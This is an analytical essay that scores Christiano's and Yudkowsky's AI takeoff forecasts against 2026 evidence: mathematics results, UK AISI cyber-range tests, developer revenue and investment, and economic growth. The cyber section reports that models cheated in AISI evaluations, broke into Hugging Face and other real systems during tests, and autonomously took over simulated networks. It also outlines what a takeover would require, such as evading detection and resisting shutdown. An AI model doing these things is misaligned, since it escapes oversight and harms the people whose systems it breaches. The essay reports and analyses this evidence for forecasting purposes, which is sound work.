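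The most abrupt change in the record is the move from a minor open problem to a Millennium Prize problem in eight months. Some of that change came from the amount of work done. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. Human ideas may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

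Yudkowsky was closer to right about speed. AI took fourteen months to go from Olympiad gold, which talented teenagers win every year, to solving a problem that professionals had failed to solve for generations. A forecaster who expected AI to remain a mediocre mathematician for many years would have been badly wrong.

The form of the progress fits Christiano's view better. Every step had a recognisable weaker precursor, and two companies reached gold within days of each other. Developers were also investing heavily in mathematics, where a computer could often check the answers, so his theory predicts steady gains there. He seems to have been right that people would see the intermediate systems, but wrong about how long they would have with them.

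### Simulated company networks

AI's record in breaking into networks is shorter and much less even. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks this ability partly by measuring the length of small, self-contained tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

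Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed within weeks, then went well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* doesn't say how far above, because the tests had too few hard tasks to measure it. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

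AISI's larger tests are simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. The smaller one, The Last Ones, is weakly defended, and AISI built an attack route into it. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Zero Energy, the hardest network so far, has stronger defences and no built-in route.

| Network | Model | Runs that took over the whole network |
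|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting only full takeovers makes both rises look more sudden than they were. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, a weaker precursor released two months earlier, completed 16.

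As in the earlier five-step example, a long chain also magnifies small improvements in the success rate at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 3 runs in 10, and at 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. The steps weren't equal, but a model that rarely makes mistakes can still double its rate of complete success by making slightly fewer mistakes.

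#### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected it to stay difficult for a long time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, but the medians are more representative. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models passed every run, so pass rates alone would not have shown this improvement.

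Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a network that had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside, and none about whether they could avoid being noticed.

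None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors always succeeded, since all three were tested on the same network. AISI thinks, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time or computing power. In separate work, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can convert this result into years of earlier progress. AISI had also reported in July finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Both are reasons to look for a graded measure from another source.

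The security company Irregular has one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of model on tests with partial scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Real systems, "Medium" | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Real systems, "Hard" | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Real systems, "Elite" | 0% | 0% | – |

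GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so these are large gains for a few months, compared with a rise of about 0.3 logits a month in FrontierMath scores. But a model that succeeds in 27% of attack scenarios is a clear precursor to one that succeeds in 59%. On Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra looks like an unusually large improvement in an ability Sol already had. On AISI's network, the change from Sol to Astra was from always failing to always succeeding.

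The likely cause is general improvement rather than a special hacking method. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, without explicit training. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview quickly, which supports this view, because two companies are unlikely to have found the same special method within weeks of each other.

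A gradualist could call hacking a neglected measure, the kind that Christiano expects to jump. That defence is reasonable, but dangerous abilities will often be ones that developers aren't trying to improve. If such abilities tend to jump, steady progress in the abilities customers pay for would give little warning about the ones that matter most for safety.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview above trend?

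Mythos Preview was the first model in 2026 that many people saw as a break in the trend. It was far ahead in hacking, but whether it was ahead in general depends mostly on which earlier models you compare it with.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's capability index, probably using more benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on it than Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year, so that is about six months of progress. The formula used for other technologies subtracts the two months between the releases, which makes Mythos Preview a jump of about four months.

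Anthropic also estimated how much its trend had steepened, but the estimate depended heavily on a single model. Progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with the next release, Opus 4.6.

On Epoch's scale, the jump is very small. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161, though Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this is slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at a little over 159 on the day of the announcement. Even if 161 is right, Mythos Preview was only about six weeks ahead of the industry trend.

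Todd's best guess was that the two indices disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and other work for AI agents, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes more from mathematics. But a commenter under the essay pointed out that the estimate of 161 is Anthropic's own score converted to Epoch's scale. Both figures therefore come from the same tests, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain the difference between them.

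A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and Google. Todd mentions that its earlier models lagged on Epoch's index, so a model that only caught up would look like a leap compared with Anthropic's previous ones. On this explanation, Mythos Preview was a small jump for Anthropic but close to ordinary progress for the field.

Model size probably explains much of that company-level jump. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. A developer can't keep multiplying model size by five every two months. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research rather than help from AI, but it hasn't published the details.

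Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's old trend. If a new training method had produced most of Mythos Preview's gain, and Anthropic had been able to use it in both models, Opus 4.7 should have been above trend too. But Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in development to benefit, so its result is only moderate evidence that the gain came more from size than from method.

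Later releases didn't continue the steeper trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index in June, hardly more than the estimate for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview is therefore poor evidence for an abrupt takeoff in general capability, though it was part of a real acceleration in hacking that GPT-6 Astra took further.

### Did economic value come before danger?

Gradualists expect AI to create large economic value before any system could take over the world. Large value did come first for the best-measured dangerous capability so far. AI companies' annualized revenue was already in the tens of billions of dollars when Mythos Preview beat AISI's small network in April 2026.

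This supports the gradualist view only weakly, because Yudkowsky's view also allows AI to become a big business first. And if hacking skill is a by-product of better programming, the improvements customers were paying for also made the models dangerous, although the models' commercial value rose somewhat ahead of the danger.

Christiano's economic argument assumes that developers sell each new ability as soon as it is useful. But Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because it could be used to attack other people's computers. If developers start keeping their best systems private, the most dangerous model in the world may earn very little.

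#### Dangerous, but not able to take over

One definition of "dangerous" hacking ability is OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model meets it if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra meets this standard, and AISI says the Zero Energy result supports the rating.

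OpenAI tightened its safeguards before launching GPT-6 Astra. In tests that SecurityWeek describes, the model declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models have already caused trouble outside simulations. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test in July 2026. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or keys.

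Criminals were slower to take advantage than the test results might suggest. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. There was still no such rise on 3 November, when the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said it had in fact been seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

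Even those attacks used no new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers relied mainly on existing hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In AISI's tests, open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, though AISI warned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps. Deployment friction therefore seems to slow attackers too, but in this case it gave defenders months rather than years.

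Taking over the world would require far more than any of these tests measured. A system would have to stay hidden from people looking for it, keep its access when they responded, and get enough money, computing power and physical control that nobody could switch it off. Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. The order in which value and danger have appeared so far therefore doesn't test the gradualists' main prediction, which is about what happens before a system can do all of those things.

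## Revenue and investment

Both views allow AI to earn a lot of money before it becomes dangerous, so the useful evidence is how revenue grows. Since 2024, the leading AI companies' revenue has risen through many intermediate levels, as Christiano expected, but several times faster than he guessed.

### Run rate and booked revenue

When a company grows this fast, its annualized revenue (the run rate) is far above its booked revenue, the amount recorded in its accounts for a past period. If revenue grows at a constant rate and ends the year ten times higher, the final run rate is about two and a half times the revenue booked that year.

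| Date | Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Anthropic | $87 million |
| December 2024 | Anthropic | $1 billion |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | $9 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic | $71 billion |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion |
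| End of October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion |

Most of the early Anthropic figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The May 2026 figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the July 2026 figure comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-market data company Sacra. The last two figures are Anthropic's own, as reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table includes only recent figures for OpenAI because the company is still private and its figures are mostly leaked and use differing definitions.

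Anthropic's booked revenue supports its run rates. According to Sacra, the prospectus for its November 2026 public offering shows revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Multiplied by four, the second-quarter figure is $46 billion, close to the run rate in May, and the third-quarter figure is $68 billion, between the run rates for July and September. Anthropic booked about $33 billion over the nine months, less than half its run rate at the end of that period.

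Run rate and annual revenue can also give different growth rates for the same year. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold during 2025, while its revenue for the year was 12 times that of 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The revenue figure compares two whole years, so it partly reflects growth during 2024.

OpenAI's numbers are harder to reconcile. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Two months later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as at the end of September. The first figure is about 40% higher than the second for nearly the same date.

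OpenAI's booked revenue supports the lower figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue grew nearly 50% in the quarter. At that growth rate, a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue should end the quarter at an annual rate of about $49 billion. The higher figure may come from a more generous definition. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked how it calculates the number.

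### How changing shares bend the total

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more use from it. In spring 2026 he calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing about 8-fold a year in early 2026. He left out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

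Part of that acceleration was real, but total revenue can grow faster even if no company does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and multiplies it by ten:

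| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total | Faster company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | – | 9% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 3.6 times | 25% |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 4.8 times | 53% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 6.7 times | 79% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 100,000 | 108,100 | 8.5 times | 93% |

On a logarithmic graph, each company's revenue is a straight line, while the total gets steeper every year. The total's growth is the average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year. In the first year, that is 0.91 × 3 + 0.09 × 10, or about 3.6. The total's growth can approach 10 but cannot exceed it unless the faster company speeds up.

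In spring 2026 Todd thought the crucial question was what would happen once Anthropic made up most of the total. If Anthropic kept growing at something like its old rate, the industry's growth would accelerate. But it might slow to OpenAI's rate, because it would have little market share left to take. By August Anthropic had passed OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Fortune in December 2025 that this was perhaps the most likely outcome within a year.

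Growth in Anthropic's booked revenue then slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, about the same as OpenAI's. Together the two companies booked around $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. If that pace lasted a year, their revenue would grow about 4.7 times, which was also Todd's figure for 2025. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for two months. So the surge of early 2026 hasn't become a lasting break from the trend in the two companies' combined revenue, although accounts covering only three quarters are limited evidence.

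### The surge of early 2026

Changing shares can't explain Anthropic's own surge. Todd noted that its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which would be 81-fold growth over a full year. He doubted this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power for sale and there was a limit to how much Anthropic could raise its prices.

The formula used earlier for ships and missiles gives the size of this jump. Anthropic's run rate had grown about tenfold a year from January 2024 to the end of 2025. The table extends that trend from $9 billion, treating each figure as a month-end value:

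| Date in 2026 | Tenfold-a-year trend | Actual run rate | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $23 billion | $47 billion | 3.6 months |
| July | $34 billion | $65 billion | 3.3 months |
| September | $51 billion | $71 billion | 1.8 months |
| October | $61 billion | $81 billion | 1.5 months |

In May, Anthropic was earning twice what the trend implied. Because the trend is so steep, this put revenue less than four months ahead of it, and more than half of that lead had gone by October. A forecaster who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have greatly underestimated revenue in May but been fairly close for October.

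This is good evidence that growth was steady from year to year, but poor evidence that it was steady from month to month. It also depends on choosing Anthropic, the more successful of the two companies, and on a baseline of only two years. Someone who expected Anthropic to grow at OpenAI's rate of 3 to 4 times a year would have predicted a run rate of $22–29 billion for October 2026, about a third of the actual figure.

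### Christiano's guesses about coding and translation

Christiano's most specific revenue prediction in 2021 was that Codex's revenue would start below $10 million a year and double yearly. After five doublings, it would be below $320 million in 2026.

Anthropic's run rate covers more than coding tools, but $320 million is only 0.4% of it. For Christiano's curve to hold, coding would have to be a negligible part of Anthropic's business, even though the company sells largely to developers. If coding brings in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, the product category has grown from below $10 million to $8.1 billion, an average of at least 3.8 times a year. If it brings in half, the average is at least 5.3 times. Both figures exclude what OpenAI and other companies earn from coding.

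So his number was far too low, though he had offered it only as "maybe something like" the right path. Anthropic's revenue does fit the general pattern he was more committed to, in which the first version is barely useful and later ones become steadily more valuable.

During the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said he might accept a bet in which Christiano took the Codex curve and he took "literally anything else but that". Yudkowsky would have won that bet. Christiano answered that they would have to bet on whether revenue went over or under some figure, because he doubted that a product that earned nothing would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. His objection was reasonable. "Anything else" includes total failure as well as great success, so winning wouldn't have shown that Yudkowsky foresaw what happened.

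In the comments under the published transcript, Christiano made a more careful prediction about machine translation, which he guessed was worth about $100 million a year. He expected its value to grow by a factor closer to 2 than to 10 each year. More precisely, he expected most of the total growth, on a log scale, to come in years when the value grew less than threefold.

This rule is fairly easy to pass because it measures growth on a logarithmic scale. Four years of doubling multiply revenue by 16, while one explosive year might multiply it by 10. The four slow years therefore account for most of the logarithmic increase, and a product with that history passes.

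Christiano was talking only about translation, so applying the rule to AI companies' revenue is an extension. Their revenue clearly grew too fast to meet the extended rule. The total more than tripled in both years that Todd measured, and grew even faster in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold or more in 2024, in 2025 and in the first ten months of 2026. Only OpenAI's growth was just above the limit.

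Christiano wasn't very confident about the rule, however. He described a threefold threshold as roughly the 60th percentile of his guesses, which left about a 40% chance that most of the growth would come in faster years. Yudkowsky never gave a number, but if he would have put that chance at 60%, the rule's failure favours his view by 1.5 to 1, or 0.6 bits. He said his model permitted large jumps in the use of machine translation, but he was much less sure that anyone could charge high prices for it.

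Christiano also commented that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made almost as much profit in recent years. Taken literally, this is still hard to score, because the leading companies have made so little profit. If applied to revenue instead, it looks wrong. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's revenue was only $1.2 billion in the first half of the previous year.

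### Hundreds of billions, then trillions

Christiano expected that before any catastrophe, Google would spend something like hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He pictured the industry investing trillions, mostly in the hope of future profits, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Soaring valuations would help pay for the investment, and the rush to build would raise the prices of chips and other inputs. Yudkowsky said this all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

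Some of this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion in late 2026. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Landymore reports, and on 4 December its shares were 45% above their initial price. When Christiano brought up valuations in 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether they would be higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, which had risen sharply without much effect on housing or steel production. His question is still a fair response to evidence from share prices alone.

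Prices of computing power have also behaved roughly as Christiano described. They historically fell by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but Todd found that they rose by 30% over about four months leading into spring 2026.

#### Spending by the two companies

The Information puts OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, and Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion, so its costs were about $23.5 billion. A headline carried with 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. Together the companies were spending at a rate of roughly $165 billion a year. Some of that money pays for running models for customers, so the total isn't directly comparable with the $10 billion a year that Christiano thought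 the world was spending on AI research in 2021.

These accounts also bear on his statement that he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than the amount spent. His example was a company that spends $1 billion and then earns $100 billion a year. So far, the two leading companies together have spent more than they have earned. Nobody has earned a giant income from a small project, the pattern that would have counted most strongly against him.

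Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. Dina reported in September that Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in computing commitments that it largely can't cancel. By November, according to EconoTimes, its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. The two totals may not count the same agreements. The company expects $451.6 billion of the later total to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year.

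These are commitments rather than capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. Large technology companies that build data centres and rent them out do much of the capital spending behind AI. Adding Anthropic's commitments to those companies' capital spending would count many of the same chips and buildings twice, once when the owner buys them and again when Anthropic rents them. The commitments are evidence of one developer's plans, but they can't show whether the whole industry is already investing at the rate Christiano expected.

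His argument may not require trillions of dollars in investment. Yudkowsky asked in 2021 why "mere hundreds of billions" wouldn't be enough to make the field crowded. Christiano agreed that with that much investment it would be hard, though still possible, for anyone to pull ahead. Two companies with costs of $165 billion a year are close to that level by themselves.

#### How far away a trillion is

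Christiano had also said that AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year "pretty seamlessly", simply by redirecting research technology companies were already doing. The present $130 billion is therefore within the range he thought AI could reach with little disruption. It is also about an eighth of $1 trillion, so it does not yet contradict Yudkowsky's scepticism about trillions.

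The wait could be short or fairly long, depending on which growth rate continues:

| Combined growth per year | Time from $130 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| 2 times, Christiano's rate for Codex | About 3 years |
| 3.2 times, as in 2024 | 21 months |
| 4.7 times, as in 2025 | 16 months |
| 10 times, Anthropic's earlier rate | 11 months |

At the faster rates, AI revenue would pass through Christiano's intermediate levels in less time than a government usually takes to write and pass a major law. Events could then happen in the order his theory predicts and still leave people less time to prepare than his revenue guesses suggested. OpenAI's recent stall shows that even the slowest of these rates isn't guaranteed.

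### Where Yudkowsky expected a leap

Yudkowsky thought the economy rejects most modest improvements. His example was e-gold, an early digital currency. He said a version that worked 10% better would have been illegal, so progress required inventing Bitcoin, which was different enough to escape regulators. He could imagine AI earning huge sums in the same way, by selling something that governments failed to prohibit, but he didn't expect a general improvement across the economy.

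He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would look to a relatively unregulated industry such as coding tools or "anime waifus", his term for AI companions. Coding was a good choice, since Anthropic became larger than OpenAI mainly by selling to businesses, and reviewers still compare the two companies' models largely by how well they write code. Companions look like a worse choice so far. When Forlini asked OpenAI about its growth, the company pointed to advertising, cybersecurity and business customers.

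He deserves some credit for naming the right industry, but little for predicting what happened there, because he had also said years of stagnation in Codex wouldn't surprise him.

The sales record also fits his choice of industry better than his general account of the economy. Companies have bought AI at every stage, and Anthropic's revenue rose with each slightly better set of models, without a single product good enough to overcome every barrier. By the end of October it had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost. Nolan reports that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, so demand is broad but still fairly concentrated. Software is the easy case, though, and these sales don't show whether AI can get past the regulators who control medicines, houses or aircraft.

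### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and competition affects both. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that would cost $30 if a person did it, but that Anthropic's tools can do for $0.30. If the results are equally good, the customer gets $30 of work but adds only $0.30 to AI revenue. A developer with no competitors might charge $15 for the same task, making its revenue from the task 50 times higher without any improvement in its model.

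Falling prices can also make revenue understate progress. If a model's price falls by 90% and customers use five times as much of it, its developer's revenue halves while the AI does five times as much work. Todd expects price to usually be below value, because open models compete fiercely with paid ones. Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2021, but Anthropic's growth shows that revenue can rise enormously despite competition. OpenAI's stall illustrates his point better, since it came while rivals were gaining customers.

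Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, so some of its revenue depends on investors subsidizing the computing its customers use. Customers may also buy tools that don't make them more productive. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

The biggest limitation of using revenue to measure AI progress is that revenue and dangerous ability can move separately. GPT-6.2 was a commercial disappointment. Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of it, and the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed it for OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also took over Zero Energy at less than half its predecessor's median cost.

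That decoupling is small and has lasted only two months, so it hardly proves Yudkowsky's view. Years of rising revenue make an abrupt takeoff from an obscure, poorly funded project less likely, but they are much weaker evidence against one that starts inside a company already earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

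## Adoption, productivity and economic growth

AI companies could keep multiplying their sales for years without visibly changing the growth of the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $130 billion a year is around 0.1% of world output. Takeoff would pass Christiano's test only if AI made other industries produce far more, and in 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that governments would allow that.

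### Permission and cleverness

Yudkowsky's complaint about vaccines was one example of his broader claim that regulation holds back economic output. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that aircraft costs are mainly regulatory costs and that building houses is already illegal. He argued that governments could double output by opening their borders and allowing construction, but they don't, and he expected them to ban AIs from building houses too. Even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to foreign trade and hiring in place, because language is only one of them.

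He also thought world output tends to return to its previous trend after a disturbance, so he expected it to depart from that trend only when some system was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

Christiano thought some country would probably allow the factories and robots, and he also listed chips, mining equipment, power lines and data centres. Yudkowsky answered that regulators in different countries tend to make the same mistakes, such as rejecting open borders, as the whole developed world does.

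Christiano's reply requires only one permissive country, but that country has to grow extremely fast. Suppose an economy with 5% of world output starts growing by 10% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. World growth rises by about a third of a percentage point. If that economy instead doubles every year, world growth reaches 8%, 12%, 19% and 30% over the first four years. A single permissive country could therefore produce the gradual takeoff Christiano describes, if it could get enough materials and energy.

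### World and US growth

No large economy is growing nearly that fast. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

| Growth | Rate per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, IMF forecast for 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| World, IMF forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
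| World, 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US, third quarter of 2026, annualized | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Rate the four-year doubling test requires | 19% | 4 years |

World growth would have to be about six times as fast for four years. The 2026 figure doesn't isolate AI's effect, because oil prices also rose by about 41%, and the IMF thinks the AI boom offset some of the damage. The IMF forecasts 3.4% growth for 2027, but it assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the forecast is of little use for predicting growth if the boom continues.

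The American figure looks more striking, but quarterly growth varies a lot. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, with much of the acceleration coming from investment. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the stronger investment to software and the construction of AI infrastructure. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the last quarter of that year.

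Building a data centre also adds to output, whether or not the AI inside is ever useful. Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could add hundreds of billions to world output, but he doubted that the AI would then transform the rest of the economy. Construction spending can't show whether he was right about that.

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, is a better test. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 3.6% for American businesses outside farming, but only 0.3% for manufacturing. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is about the country's average since 1947. AI may be holding up productivity growth that would otherwise have been weak, but these figures don't look like a break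 in the trend. Manufacturing, where Christiano expected room for improvement, shows the least sign of a break, although a single quarter is weak evidence.

His idea that growth would turn up somewhere has more support. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that AI demand was lifting countries in the technology supply chain. By October, 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. However, the IMF described this as growth shifting between countries, depending on their exposure to AI demand and to the war that had disrupted oil supplies. The countries that make chips and servers are benefiting from others' spending on AI, but none has yet used AI to make its own economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

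### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% were using it to produce goods or services at the start, and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the reported share. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

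Joining the two series produces a sudden jump in late 2025 that comes from the change in the question's wording. Within each series, the share of firms using AI grew fairly steadily, by roughly 60% a year on the old question and 50% a year on the new one. Adoption is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

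In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found much wider use, with about 69% of firms using AI. The Census survey counts only use in the previous two weeks and includes many tiny businesses, which probably explains much of the difference.

Both surveys found very small effects. In the Census Bureau's supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI hadn't changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey of executives, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

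The surveyed executives expected only somewhat larger gains in future, forecasting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, slightly under half a percentage point a year. Even if every firm in the world achieved this, economic growth would be far below 19%. The surveys predate the stronger models of mid-2026, and executives can be wrong about their own firms, but a gradualist who expects the economy to accelerate soon has to think these forecasts are too low by a very large factor.

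In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could imagine neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005, but he didn't think that would be enough to fulfil Christiano's predictions. American businesses seem to be on course for roughly that level of adoption, so widespread adoption alone is little evidence against Yudkowsky.

### A company that doubled its code

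Software should show the effects of AI first, since programmers adopted it quickly and usually don't need a regulator's approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where conditions for such effects were unusually good. The company gave its programmers AI tools without usage limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year.

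The target was the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues normally check before adding it to the main program. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

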